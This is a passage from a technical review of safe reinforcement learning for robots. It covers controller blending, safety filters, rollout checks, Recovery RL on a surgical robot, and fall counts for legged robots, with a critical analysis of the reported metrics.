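The first term is a linear prediction fitted to past rewards. The second is a bonus that uses the matrix $V$, a summary of the features seen so far, so it is large in unfamiliar situations and shrinks with experience. For each controller, the algorithm then finds the largest amount by which another controller outperforms it on any single objective, and it picks the controller with the smallest such amount.

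Suppose that controller A scores 0 on reward and 1 on safety, and that B scores 2 on reward and 0 on safety. Choosing A loses 2 units of reward, and choosing B loses 1 unit of safety, so the rule picks B. With two controllers and two objectives, the rule always picks the controller with the higher sum of predicted reward and safety, or equivalently the higher reward minus cost. The method therefore contains the fixed exchange rate that Ray and colleagues wanted to avoid, because it assumes that the designer has scaled the objectives so that one unit of each matters equally.

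The uncertainty bonus also makes the algorithm less cautious. In unfamiliar situations, it raises a controller's estimated safety above the predicted value, so the algorithm is more likely to try that controller. This optimism is standard in bandit problems, where a bad choice costs a little money. A safety filter instead rejects actions it can't verify as safe.

Gohari and colleagues prove that the algorithm's average Pareto regret falls to zero over time. Pareto regret penalises a choice only if another controller is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. If the high-reward controller earns more reward at every step, always choosing it gives zero Pareto regret no matter how much cost it accumulates, so the theorem doesn't limit safety violations. A second theorem bounds the average loss on each objective by a number the algorithm can compute as it runs, but that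 number can be large.

They tested the method on three tasks, each with its own pair of parent controllers.

| Task | Things to avoid | High-reward parent | Low-cost parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Goal: reach a zone | Circles | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
| Point-Push: push a box to a zone | Circles and pillars | TRPO | CPO |
| Car-Button: press the lit button | Moving boxes, among others | TRPO | TRPO-Lagrangian |

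In all three, the blend's reward and cost both fell between those of the low-cost parent and the high-reward parent. Each plotted point is an average over 30 episodes.

That result is weaker than it sounds, because picking one parent by coin toss to run each whole episode would also give an average reward and an average cost between the parents', on the straight line that joins them. The blend would have to earn a reward above that line at the same cost to show that it chooses well. Gohari and colleagues plot reward and cost separately. Their only comparison with random switching is the share of steps on which the algorithm avoided an inferior controller, which was always above one half. A coin would also score above one half if steps on which neither controller was inferior count as correct.

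The low-cost parents are also not safe policies in the sense used in the earlier experiments. They were trained with a limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode, and Ray and colleagues found that CPO, the low-cost parent in Point-Push, exceeded that limit on nearly every task. If a parent exceeds the limit, a blend that takes more unsafe steps than that parent exceeds it too.

### A theorem about perfect filters

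*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* replaces the budget of 25 with zero, so the robot must never enter a state that counts as a failure. Let $\Omega^*$ be the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. An action is safe in state $s$ if every possible next state is in $\Omega^*$, and $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ is the set of such actions. A perfect filter $\phi$ leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every other action with a safe one.

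The theorem has three parts. First, learning with a perfect filter never causes a failure, whatever the learning algorithm does. Second, an algorithm guaranteed to converge on ordinary problems of this type also converges with the filter in place. Third, if a policy's return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the filtered problem, then running that policy through the same filter gives a return within $\varepsilon$ of the best that any safe policy can achieve.

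The third part follows from a short argument. Let $q(s,a)$ be the reward for executing action $a$ plus the discounted value of the state that follows. As the learned policy tries every possible proposal, the filter's outputs cover exactly the safe actions, because each safe action passes unchanged and nothing else gets through. Hence

$$\sup_{a\in A} q(s,\phi(s,a)) \;=\; \sup_{a\in A_{\text{safe}}(s)} q(s,a).$$

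The left side is the best choice for a learner with no information about the filter, and the right side is the best choice for one with exact information about which actions are safe. The same equation therefore defines the optimal return in both problems, and it has only one solution.

The argument holds whichever safe action the filter substitutes, so it covers both projection and switching. Krasowski and colleagues measured a difference in reward between the two, but that difference concerns how well learning goes in a limited time, which the theorem doesn't address.

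The assumptions are demanding. Every episode must start inside $\Omega^*$. Rewards must be bounded, and neither the robot's dynamics nor the reward may change over time, which excludes a gearbox that wears out during training. Above all, the engineer must have a perfect filter. Rejecting some safe actions shrinks the set on the right of the equation, which can lower the best return, and accepting an unsafe action removes the safety guarantee.

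### The Goal and Circle experiments

The experiments use Safety-Gymnasium's car, which has two driven wheels and a free-rolling third. In the Goal task, the car drives to a fixed goal in a walled square containing four pillars. In the Circle task, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle while staying inside a walled square. Safety Gym normally rearranges the scene for each episode, but here the walls and pillars never move, which makes the tasks easier.

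A violation is crossing the wall or hitting a pillar, and the safety calculation treats anything closer than 2 centimetres as a failure. A violation ends the episode, so violation counts are not comparable with the original benchmark's per-step costs.

Both filters use the same fallback policy, a neural network trained to keep the car away from failure. They differ in the rule for when this policy takes over.

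- The value-based filter asks a second network, trained with the fallback, how safe the situation is, and overrides the learned policy if the answer is below a threshold.
- The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback. It accepts the action only if the car slows to less than 0.01 metres a second without a failure on the way.

Across five random seeds, the rollout-based filter had no violations in either task. The value-based filter had some, but fewer than either of the unfiltered methods, CPO and soft actor-critic (SAC). SAC is a standard algorithm, and its only incentive for safety was that violations ended the episode. CPO had the most violations on Goal, and SAC had the most on Circle. The results appear as curves, without a table of totals.

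In the Goal task, both filtered policies reached the same return. CPO was far behind after the common budget of 100,000 steps and caught up only with much longer training. In the Circle task, which rewards the car for driving fast near the wall, the rollout-based filter led to faster learning and a higher final return than all the alternatives, probably because the learner wasted less time on driving that ended at the wall. These results show that filtering need not reduce return, but they don't directly test the theorem's third part, since nobody can compute the return of the best safe policy.

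The count of zero covers only the training of the task policy. The fallback had already trained for 2 million steps, 20 times the number allotted to the Goal task, without a finished filter to protect it. The researchers also chose the value-based filter's thresholds by running the experiment at several settings and keeping those with high return and few violations. Zhang and colleagues' crash totals also left out their supervisors' training.

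### Why the rollout is exact, and when it stops being exact

The rollout-based filter can guarantee safety even though a fallible network proposes the actions. Suppose that the car's current state has a checked plan, a sequence of fallback actions that brings it to a stop without a failure. The filter accepts the network's next action only if a new checked plan follows it. Otherwise, the car executes the next action of the old plan, the rest of which remains valid. The car therefore has a checked plan at every step. The plan can be finite because a stopped car among fixed obstacles stays safe indefinitely.

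Errors in the fallback network therefore reduce performance but not safety. A poor fallback fails to recover from some recoverable situations, so the filter rejects more actions than it needs to. This also means the filter isn't perfect in the theorem's sense, so it has the guarantee of safe learning but not of optimal return.

The value-based filter has no such protection, because it uses a network's estimate without checking it. A single overestimate near a wall can cause a violation. The learned risk estimates in Recovery RL have the same weakness.

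The argument for the rollout relies on the unstated assumption that the plan will unfold in the world as it did in the check. This holds in Safety-Gymnasium because the benchmark supplies no separate equations of motion and the forecast comes from the same simulator the car then drives in. On hardware, the forecast and the car's actual motion differ. Suppose the model uses a braking deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, but the real floor allows only 1.5. From 1 metre per second, the predicted stopping distance is $1/(2\cdot2)=0.25$ metres and the true one is $1/(2\cdot1.5)\approx0.33$ metres. The car overshoots by about 8 centimetres, four times the 2-centimetre margin.

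Checking again at every step helps only if there is still room to correct an error, and by the time the error shows, the fallback is already braking as hard as it can. Small errors also accumulate. If each simulated step misplaces the car by up to $w$ and the errors add, a plan of $n$ steps can be wrong by up to $nw$, so over 100 steps a 2-centimetre margin tolerates only 0.2 millimetres of error per step. The researchers recommend the most permissive filter available, but such a filter intervenes as late as possible, which leaves the least room for these errors.

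The theorem can accommodate a mismatch. Its definition of a safe action covers every next state that could occur, so an engineer can include all disturbances up to some bound, though this makes the safe set smaller. A single rollout is then no longer enough, because the plan has to work for every disturbance within the bound. This can be tested in simulation with *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark that can deliberately disturb a robot's commands, measurements and mass properties. The Goal and Circle experiments include no such disturbance.

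### Rollouts that guard a robot arm

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles*, Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues (2024) measured, also in simulation, what happens when the rollout does not match the world. Their robot arm must avoid colliding with itself, a table and moving obstacles. Before each 0.1-second action, a background simulation runs the proposed action and then $N$ steps of a backup policy trained to avoid collisions. If it finds a collision, the backup policy acts instead. They state that the method prevents collisions provided that the background simulation accurately reflects reality and a collision-free backup plan is found at least every $N+1$ steps.

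The experiments used three scenes. In the Space scene, a model space station and an asteroid circle the arm on fixed orbits. In the Ball scene, balls fly at the arm from random directions. In the Human scene, a person reaches for random points without paying attention to the robot. The Ball and Human scenes also had a predictable version, in which the background simulation had access to the upcoming movements of the balls or the person. A policy that chose random actions stood in for the learned policy. The table gives the average number of seconds until a collision for rollouts of different lengths, and the intervention rate for the 2-second rollout.

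| Scene | No rollout | 0.5 s | 2 s | 3 s | Intervention rate at 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 2.7 | 170 | over 2,000 | over 2,000 | 7.5% |
| Ball, predictable | 3.8 | 69 | 165 | 182 | 7.5% |
| Ball, random | 3.6 | 64 | 160 | 116 | 7.1% |
| Human, predictable | 3.7 | 701 | over 2,000 | over 2,000 | 4.3% |
| Human, random | 3.7 | 63 | 72 | 65 | 4.5% |

The two Human rows differ only in whether the rollout used the hand's actual future path. With a 2-second rollout, using it raised the time to a collision from 72 seconds to over 2,000. The physics of the arm was the same in both rows, so a robot with a perfect model of itself can still collide if its forecast of its surroundings is wrong. The intervention rate hardly changed between the rows, so it didn't show the difference in safety.

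Longer rollouts stop helping once the forecast is unreliable. In the random Ball scene, extending the rollout from 2 to 3 seconds shortened the time to a collision from 160 to 116 seconds. This scene stays dangerous even with good forecasts, because new balls keep coming and no position is permanently safe.

Moving obstacles also take away the safe stop that the car's filter depends on. When Kiemel and colleagues used braking instead of the dodging policy, the arm stopped in about 0.3 seconds, and collisions, all with moving obstacles, occurred after 14 to 32 seconds on average.

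Rollouts are also hard to use on hardware because they are slow to compute. On a desktop processor, simulating 0.5 seconds ahead was slower than real time in every scene, and simulating 2 seconds ahead took 2.3 to 5.2 times as long as the motion being checked. Kiemel and colleagues therefore trained risk networks to predict the outcome of a rollout. These networks need less than a fifth of real time, but they also make mistakes. With a risk network in place, policies trained to reach for targets went between 423 and 1,647 seconds before a collision in the Space scene, between 69 and 89 in the Ball scene, and between 96 and 191 in the Human scene. Stricter thresholds usually increased the time between collisions but reduced the number of targets reached.

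All of these figures come from simulation. The hardware test is a video of a KUKA iiwa arm carrying out a reaching policy trained in the Space scene. Kiemel and colleagues assumed that the station and the asteroid moved as they had in training, so the arm did not have to detect or predict an unfamiliar obstacle. They leave uncertainty in sensor measurements to future work. The demonstration supports their claims that the networks run fast enough and that a real arm can follow the smooth trajectories. They report no number of runs, running time, intervention rate or collision count for the hardware, so the simulated times to collision cannot be compared with hardware results.

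## Recovery RL in six simulated tasks and on a physical robot

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) trained a blend directly on a robot and counted both its successes and its violations, four years before Kiemel and colleagues' hardware demonstration. The blend switches between two learned policies. One pursues the task reward and ignores safety. The other, the recovery policy, tries only to lower the risk of a violation, and it takes over when a safety critic predicts too much risk. The designer supplies no model of the robot and no map of the obstacles, so the blend learns about danger only from examples.

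### From recorded violations to a switch

Training starts with offline data, which the researchers collect before the learned policy takes its first action. The examples are meant to show different ways of breaking the constraint and don't have to show the task succeeding. For the navigation tasks and the physical robot, the researchers started the robot in random places and steered it into the nearest obstacle. For the tasks with blocks, they guided a gripper towards the target and added noise to its commands once it was close, so it often knocked blocks over.

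From these records, the safety critic learns to estimate how risky an action is. Let $c_t$ be 1 if the state $s_t$ violates the constraint and 0 otherwise. The risk of taking action $u_t$ is

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,u_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},u_{t+1})\big].$$

A violation ends the episode, so a violating state has a risk of 1. Elsewhere, the risk is the average risk at the next step, multiplied by a discount $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ between 0 and 1. Training moves the critic's estimate for each recorded action towards the right-hand side. The critic is a pair of networks, and the method uses the higher of their estimates.

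The recovery policy takes over when $Q_{\text{risk}}(s,u_L)$ exceeds the threshold $\varepsilon$. This risk is a discounted probability, so a violation that is certain to happen $n$ steps ahead has a risk of $\gamma_{\text{risk}}^n$. The robot experiments used $\gamma_{\text{risk}}=0.55$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$. Since $0.55^5\approx0.0503$ and $0.55^6\approx0.028$, a perfect critic would trigger the switch five steps before a certain collision. If the only danger is on the next step, the switch happens once the chance of a collision exceeds $0.05/0.55$, or about 9%. The settings for the simulated tasks give between two and eight steps of warning.

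Suppose that the robot's instrument is close to an obstacle, and the learned policy proposes a move with a 20% chance of touching it at once. If it misses, the risk at the next step is 0.04. Then

$$Q_{\text{risk}} = 0.55\,(0.2\times1 + 0.8\times0.04) \approx 0.128,$$

which is above 0.05, so the recovery policy acts instead. With a 2% chance of contact, the risk would be $0.55\,(0.02+0.98\times0.04)\approx0.033$, and the learned policy would keep control.

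The robot executes the recovery policy's action without checking how risky it is. The critic also estimates risk assuming that the blended policy, including the recovery policy, will choose all later actions. If the critic overestimates the recovery policy's safety, the robot switches to that policy too late.

Thananjeyan and colleagues tried two kinds of recovery policy. One is a network trained to output actions with a low estimated risk, much as DDPG trains its actor to output actions with a high estimated value. The other is a planner that uses a learned model of the robot's motion to find the actions with the lowest total risk over the next 5 to 15 steps.

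### Crediting the learned policy with the recovery action

When the recovery policy takes over, the robot executes the recovery action instead of the one the learned policy proposed. The critic and the recovery policy train on the executed action. The learned policy trains on a relabelled record, which pairs the action it proposed with the reward and next state that the executed action produced.

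Relabelling gives the learned policy information that it would otherwise lack, though it looks like a mistake. Suppose the learned policy drives towards a wall in a maze and the recovery policy backs away. The relabelled record shows that proposing to drive at the wall moves the robot backwards, so the learned policy finds another way to make progress. Without relabelling, the record would show only that backing away moves the robot backwards, and the learned policy might keep proposing to drive at the wall. In a test on one of the block tasks, the version without relabelling rarely succeeded. Thananjeyan and colleagues report on their project page that, when the full method was learning a simulated maze, the robot at first bounced back and forth as the recovery policy kept it off the walls. By the end of training, it reached the goal with few takeovers.

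Like the theorem about perfect filters, relabelling treats the recovery policy as part of an unchanging environment, but here the critic and recovery policy keep learning during training. Thananjeyan and colleagues' argument that the blend should improve assumes that both stay fixed after the offline stage. With relabelling, the learned policy also doesn't learn what a rejected action would have done, so it may be unsafe on its own, like the drone policies that came to depend on their filter.

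### Six simulated tasks

The simulated tasks range from a point moving on a plane to a gripper that must lift a red block without toppling its neighbours. The last two columns give the share of violations that happened while the recovery policy was already in control.

| Task | What counts as a violation | Violating states in the offline data | Share during recovery: network | Share during recovery: planner |
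|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | Hitting an obstacle or boundary | 455 of 8,000 | – | – |
| Navigation 2 | Hitting an obstacle or boundary | 778 of 8,000 | – | 100% |
| Maze | Hitting a wall | 1,163 of 10,000 | 83% | 86% |
| Object Extraction | Tilting a block by 15° or more | 363 of 20,000 | 95% | 98% |
| Object Extraction with a moving arm | Tilting a block or touching the other arm | 896 of 20,000 | 55% | 27% |
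| Image Maze, seen through a camera | Hitting a wall | 3,466 of 20,000 | 72% | 58% |

The cumulative count is therefore a number of episodes, not of unsafe steps as in Safety Gym, because each violation ends its episode.

Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with six other methods, over ten runs per task. All used SAC for the learned policy. One ignored violations and another subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward. The other four had the same offline data and the same kind of critic as Recovery RL, but used the critic's estimates to train a single policy for both speed and safety. These included a Lagrangian method and SQRL, which adds a filter that resamples the policy's action until the critic's estimate is acceptable.

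The main score was the ratio

$$R = \frac{1+\text{cumulative successes}}{1+\text{cumulative violations}}.$$

Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method, depending on the task. The paper shows cumulative successes and violations as curves, without a table of totals. Recovery RL succeeded about as often as the next best method, or more often, on every task except the one with the moving arm, and it was among the methods with the fewest violations. Any method with fewer violations also succeeded less often. Violations were very rare in both Navigation tasks. On the two block tasks, the planner did much better than the network, and the researchers suspect that planning makes up for some of the critic's errors.

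In Maze and Object Extraction, most violations happened after the switch to the recovery policy. The critic had detected the danger, but either the recovery policy couldn't escape it or the warning came too late. The shares for some other tasks are unreliable. In an earlier preprint with three runs per task, Thananjeyan and colleagues reported the planner's share on the moving-arm task as 83%, compared with 27% after ten runs.

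### Contacts on a surgical robot

The hardware was the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with thin, cable-driven arms. Thananjeyan and colleagues describe it as costly and delicate, which makes safe learning important. The policy received a small image from an overhead camera. Starting from either of two positions, it had to bring the instrument's tip within 2 millimetres of a target without touching red 3D-printed obstacles. Training took place on the robot, so no policy had to transfer from a simulator.

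A violation was a detected contact with an obstacle. The researchers trained another network to detect contact from motor currents and joint positions. They don't report how often this detector was wrong, although its errors would affect both the violation count and what the critic learned. Like Safety Gym's cost, the count doesn't measure force. Successes depended on the robot's own position readings, which cable stretch and friction can make slightly inaccurate.

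They ran each method three times and compared Recovery RL with only the unconstrained and Lagrangian methods. Recovery RL used the network as its recovery policy. It generally had more successes and fewer violations than both, and its ratio was three times that of the next best method. The totals again appear only as curves. The unconstrained method never made progress from the harder starting position.

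The learned policy, not the recovery policy, was in control during every one of Recovery RL's violations on the surgical robot, which means that the critic had rated each action as safe enough. In most simulated tasks the critic often detected the danger before a violation, and Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that a robot could then call a human supervisor. That wouldn't have prevented any of the contacts on the surgical robot, because the critic gave no warning before them.

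The Recovery RL paper doesn't report whether anything was damaged, and it lists no repairs, replaced parts or emergency stops. Contacts with the small plastic obstacles were probably mild, but the experiment can't show how often a contact would have broken something.

A second task on the same robot had no obstacles to hit. The instrument had to avoid an invisible zone in the middle of the workspace, and position readings determined whether it had entered. In the earlier preprint, Thananjeyan and colleagues reported a ratio 12 times that of the next best method on this task.

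### Whether the two advantages can be compared

The figures for simulation and hardware look close enough to suggest that the advantage carried over, but the experiments differed in almost every respect.

| | Simulated tasks | Robot with obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per method | 10 | 3 |
| Other methods | 6 | 2 |
| Recovery policy | Network and planner | Network |
| Successes | At least about equal to the next best on five of six tasks | Generally the most |
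| Violations | Among the fewest | Generally the fewest |
| Ratio against the next best method | 2 to 20 times | 3 times |

No simulated task reproduced the surgical robot and its obstacles, so the simulated and physical trials are not matched. The hardware trials also left out four of the comparison methods, any of which might have beaten the Lagrangian one and reduced Recovery RL's lead over the next best method. The results support only a weaker conclusion, that Recovery RL did better than two alternatives on one real task, as it had in simulation.

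The simulated range also changed, from 2–80 times in the earlier preprint to 2–20 times in the peer-reviewed 2021 article by Thananjeyan and colleagues. The preprint averaged three runs per task, and the ratio rises sharply when violations are few, so one unusually clean run could easily dominate the average.

### What the ratio hides

A method with 10 successes and 1 violation has a ratio of $11/2=5.5$, and so does a method with 1,000 successes and 181 violations ($1001/182=5.5$). If every violation risks breaking a gearbox, the second method is a much worse choice, but the ratio doesn't reflect this. The ratio is also the same, 1, for a robot that never moves and for one that succeeds 500 times and crashes 500 times.

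The ratio is also most sensitive when violations are rare. After 99 successes, a first violation lowers it from 100 to 50, while a tenth lowers it only from 10 to about 9.1. With no violations, the ratio is the number of successes plus one, and it keeps rising as long as training continues. A 20-fold advantage can therefore mean that one method had 19 violations and the other had none, or that they had 1,999 and 99. It may also depend on when the researchers stopped training.

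For a physical robot, the total successes and total violations, along with the number of episodes, are more useful than the ratio of the two totals. Thananjeyan and colleagues plotted the totals, but they tuned every method to maximise the ratio, so they may not have tested settings that would have given a method fewer violations but also fewer successes.

### Violations before the count begins

The ratio covers only online training, when the learned policy practises, and excludes violations in the offline data. For the surgical robot's offline data, the researchers deliberately drove the instrument into the obstacles, and 649 of the 6,000 records (about 11%) contain a violating state. Some of these records may be consecutive moments of one contact, so there were at most 649 separate contacts.

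Including these violations could greatly change the result. Suppose that two methods each succeed 100 times during online training, one with 10 violations and the other with 30. The first method's ratio is 2.8 times the second's. If both also needed the 649 offline violations, counting them would reduce that advantage to $680/660$, or 3%. An unconstrained method needs no offline data, so even with 200 violations it would have touched the obstacles less often in total than either.

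There are reasons not to count the two kinds of violation equally. A person can choose slow, gentle contacts for the offline data, such as tipping a glass over gently instead of shattering it, an example Thananjeyan and colleagues give. The data may already exist from other tasks, and it can be reused for many training runs. For the invisible-zone task, 10,000 records took about three hours to collect. In Object Extraction, Thananjeyan and colleagues found that 1,000 records were enough for good performance, instead of the usual 20,000. At the same share of violations, 1,000 records would contain about 18 violating states, compared with 363 in 20,000. They don't report a similar reduction for the robot.

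In Object Extraction, performance fell sharply when the critic and recovery policy had no offline training, and much less when they were trained offline but stopped learning afterwards. Most of what the method learned about danger therefore came from violations in the offline data, which the violation count leaves out.

### Recovery RL as a baseline in 2026

By 2026, researchers were using parts of Recovery RL as a baseline for newer methods. Three such tests changed the algorithm too much to count as replications. *SafeExplorer* (2026) kept the relabelling rule but replaced the learned critic with a distance rule and used a different type of learning algorithm, in which relabelling biases the updates. Its results therefore reflect how the data was handled and provide little evidence about learned risk estimates.

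Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested Recovery RL's critic in *Failure-Aware RL*. Their own method uses a learned model to predict the next few steps and adds up the predicted violations. In one version, they replaced that calculation with Recovery RL's critic and kept the rest. The table gives the average number of episodes with a failure during a million steps of simulated training. A failure was an event that would need human help, such as pushing an object out of reach.

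| Task | Predictive model | Recovery RL's critic | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push within bounds | 951 | 1,251 | 32% |
| Soccer within bounds | 879 | 1,687 | 92% |
| Push a fragile object past a wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 25% |
| Push around a vase | 1,915 | 2,175 | 14% |

The last difference is well within the spread between runs. Recovery RL's critic did worst with the rolling ball, where a small early error has large effects later. Even the better method had hundreds or thousands of failures, which would be far too many on a real robot. Li and colleagues also replaced their recovery policy, which had learned from demonstrations, with a planner, and failures rose on all four tasks. In the original experiments the planner had worked better for handling blocks, so its advantage seems to depend on the task and on how the alternative is trained. Li and colleagues ran hardware trials on a Franka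 arm, but not with Recovery RL's critic.

*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) reports a hardware comparison closer to the original. Its baseline switches to a recovery policy when a critic's risk estimate is too high. The paper labels this baseline SQRL, although the switch is closer to Recovery RL's. Unlike in the original, the recovery policy learned from human demonstrations, and the learned policy trains on executed actions without relabelling. SEVI adds a second trigger that hands over control when the critic has seen too little similar data for its estimate to be reliable.

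They tested both in two simulated tasks and on a Franka arm that had to plug in a USB connector. On the real arm, an unsafe event was excessive contact force or entry into a forbidden region of the circuit board. A continuous failure counted as one event until a reset. The table gives the average number of unsafe events per training run, with the final policy's success rate in brackets.

| Task | No recovery policy | Risk threshold | SEVI |
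|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a block from a stack, simulated | 270 (67%) | 220 (75%) | 154 (81%) |
| Fit a nut on a peg, simulated | 450 (52%) | 358 (61%) | 310 (67%) |
| Insert a USB connector, real arm | 56 (71%) | 35 (68%) | 15 (83%) |

The threshold alone reduced unsafe events by 19% and 20% in simulation and by 38% on the real arm. The arm result shows a benefit on a second robot, over three runs of three hours each. Because the tasks differ, it doesn't show that such switches work better on hardware than in simulation. The remaining 35 events on the arm amount to one every five minutes.

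The baseline's critic probably failed to detect many of them. In a separate test on recorded trials, it identified 58% of the unsafe USB trials, and 51% after Shithil and Liu added unfamiliar objects and rearranged the cables. It identified 77% in the simulated block task but only 23% in the simulated nut task, so detection can be weak in simulation too.

As in the original, the count of unsafe events begins with online training, so it excludes the 50 recorded failures that Shithil and Liu first used to set SEVI's thresholds for each task. On the USB task, SEVI had fewer unsafe events than that, roughly 45, in its three training runs combined.

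## Falls of legged robots in simulated and real training

A legged robot that loses its balance drops its full weight onto its joints and sensors, whereas a robot arm that touches an obstacle can usually carry on. Falls are also easier to define and count than contacts, and two studies use them as their main measure of safety. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) trained a real four-legged robot with a recovery policy ready to take over. *SafeExplorer* (July 2026) worked entirely in simulation, so it could run each method ten times and accept tens of thousands of falls. Both studies switch to the recovery policy using a hand-written rule about the robot's posture instead of Recovery RL's learned risk threshold.

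### Switching on posture

Yang and colleagues define a trigger set $C$ of states where the robot is close to falling but the recovery policy should still be able to keep it from falling. Their simulated robot, a 24-kilogram Unitree Laikago, is in the trigger set if its body is lower than 0.40 metres or higher than 0.55 metres, if it rolls or pitches by more than 0.26 radians (about 15°), if it moves sideways faster than 0.5 metres a second, or if it rolls faster than 0.5 radians a second. A body height below 0.1 metres counts as a fall.

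The recovery policy takes over as soon as the robot enters $C$. If it gave up control at the first state outside $C$, the two policies might alternate rapidly, so the rule has a second test:

$$u_t = \begin{cases} u_S & \text{if } s_t \in C\\ u_S & \text{if } u_S \text{ acted at } t-1 \text{ and the forecast enters } C \text{ within } w \text{ steps}\\ u_L & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The forecast uses a simplified model of the robot to predict where the learned policy would take it. Each step lasts 0.016 seconds, so the forecast covers 0.16 seconds at the default of $w=10$ steps.

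Both policies choose features of the gait, such as the stepping frequency and the share of time each foot spends in the air, and a model predictive controller converts these into motor torques 250 times a second. An untrained policy therefore produces a strange gait instead of random jerks. During training, Yang and colleagues relabel the data as in Recovery RL and also subtract 1 from the reward at every step where the recovery policy acts.

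The table shows how the forecast affected a simulated catwalk task, in which the robot learns to walk with its left and right feet close together.

| Controller | Falls | Uses of the recovery policy | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 551 | 106,280 | 1,517 |
| 0.16 s forecast | 335 | 116,155 | 1,575 |
| 0.32 s forecast | 204 | 194,198 | 1,433 |
| Recovery RL | 603 | 485,633 | 894 |

Looking further ahead prevented falls with little loss of return. Tightening the trigger set was a worse trade-off. When Yang and colleagues halved the limits on sideways speed and roll rate, falls dropped only from 335 to 275, while the return dropped from 1,575 to 677. Their version of Recovery RL may have intervened so often because its critic was trained on a policy that tries to fall.

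The 335 falls occurred in 13,600 training trajectories, a rate of 2.46%. The rate was 7.19% for balancing on two legs and 9.50% for pacing, in which the legs on each side move together. Yang and colleagues attribute the pacing falls partly to the sudden change of gait when the recovery policy takes over. Across the simulated tasks, their method resulted in 48.6% fewer falls on average than the methods they compared it with.

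### Four falls on a real robot

The hardware experiments used a different robot, the 12.7-kilogram Unitree A1, and a different blend. Yang and colleagues tried a learned recovery policy and a model predictive controller that they had tuned in simulation. The controller worked better on the real robot, possibly because it has fewer adjustable parameters and so depends less on the simulator's details. The forecast took too much computation, so they set $w=0$ and let each recovery last one second. The hardware blend therefore lacked the test that had prevented many of the simulated catwalk falls.

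| Task | Data collected | Total hardware time | Falls | Share of steps under recovery | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient gait | 45 min | 94 min | 0 | 20%, falling to almost 0% | 34% less energy than a standard trot |
| Catwalk | 29 min | 87 min | 0 | 6.8% in the first update | Feet 41% closer together |
| Two-leg balance | 28 min | 115 min | 4 | 82.5%, falling to 67.5% | Up to four jumps in a row |

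The robot needed no manual reset in the first two tasks, and Yang and colleagues do not report the number of manual resets for two-leg balance. The times come from the project page, which separates data collection from the time the robot spent walking back to its starting position. The paper's abstract gives "less than five falls" in 115 minutes of hardware time, which matches the two-leg task alone. Yang (2022) reports exactly four falls in *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World*.

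The fall rate seems to have been lower on hardware than in simulation. A hardware trajectory lasted 400 steps, or between 3.2 and 6.4 seconds, depending on which of the paper's step lengths applies. The 28 minutes of two-leg data would then contain roughly 260 to 530 trajectories, and four falls would be a rate of 0.8% to 1.5%, compared with 7.19% in simulation. This doesn't show that the simulator overestimated falls, because the real robot began the two-leg task with a policy already trained in simulation and so skipped the early stage of learning, when its movements would have been clumsiest. The robots and recovery policies also differed.

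The two-leg result is also mainly a test of the recovery policy, which still controlled two-thirds of the steps at the end of training.

No policy trained on the A1 without a recovery policy, so the experiment can't show how many falls the recovery policy prevented. Yang and colleagues left out most comparison methods because these couldn't collect even ten trajectories, about a minute of movement, without a fall. That suggests falls are frequent without protection, but it isn't a measured rate. They also show a clip of the robot without the recovery policy, but don't give a fall count. The only numerical comparison on hardware covers the first catwalk update, in which neither the new method nor Recovery RL had a fall. The recovery policy was in control for 6.8% of the steps with the new method and 75.6% with Recovery RL.

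The fall counts also exclude any falls during earlier tuning. Yang and colleagues adjusted the trigger set on the real A1 by running a random policy until they found limits that kept the robot from falling, and they don't report how often it fell before that. Their project page shows failures in the two-leg task with a looser trigger set, where the recovery policy took over too late to spread the robot's feet.

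### Learning from a blend of two policies

In SafeExplorer, the recovery policy is a network trained in advance to stand the robot up and keep it steady. It takes over whenever the robot leaves a safe region

$$\mathcal{R}(d) = \{s : D(s) \le d\},$$

where $D(s)$ measures how far the robot's height and tilt are from normal standing. For the simulated Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot with 12 motors, $D$ is the length of the vector $(z-0.3,\ \text{roll},\ \text{pitch})$, with the height $z$ in metres and the angles in radians. The radius $d$ starts small and grows steadily during training, so the learned policy gets more freedom as it improves.

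The learned policy trains with PPO, which assumes that this policy chose all the actions in the data. In a blend, the recovery policy chose some of them, so relabelled data biases the update. The masked gradient theorem gives a correction. Let $\pi_\theta$ be the learned policy with parameters $\theta$, and $\mu$ the recovery policy. The probability of a trajectory $\tau$ is

$$p(\tau) = p(s_1)\prod_{s_t\in\mathcal{R}}\pi_\theta(u_t|s_t)\prod_{s_t\notin\mathcal{R}}\mu(u_t|s_t)\prod_t P(s_{t+1}|s_t,u_t),$$

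where $P$ describes the robot's physics. Only the first product depends on $\theta$. Differentiating the expected return of the blend, $J_{\text{mix}}$, therefore gives

$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{mix}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{s_t\in\mathcal{R}}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(u_t|s_t)\Big)\,r(\tau)\Big],$$

where $r(\tau)$ is the return of the whole trajectory. The sum omits every step on which the recovery policy acted, but the return still includes what happened during those steps.

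Suppose that a robot either leans, with probability $p$, or stays upright. Staying upright earns a return of 8. Leaning always triggers the recovery policy, which succeeds nine times in ten and then earns 5, and otherwise falls and earns 0, so the average is 4.5. The blend's expected return is $4.5p+8(1-p)$, and its slope in $p$ is $-3.5$. The theorem gives the same slope, because the terms for leaning and standing average to

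$$p\cdot\frac{1}{p}\cdot4.5 \;-\; (1-p)\cdot\frac{1}{1-p}\cdot8 = -3.5.$$

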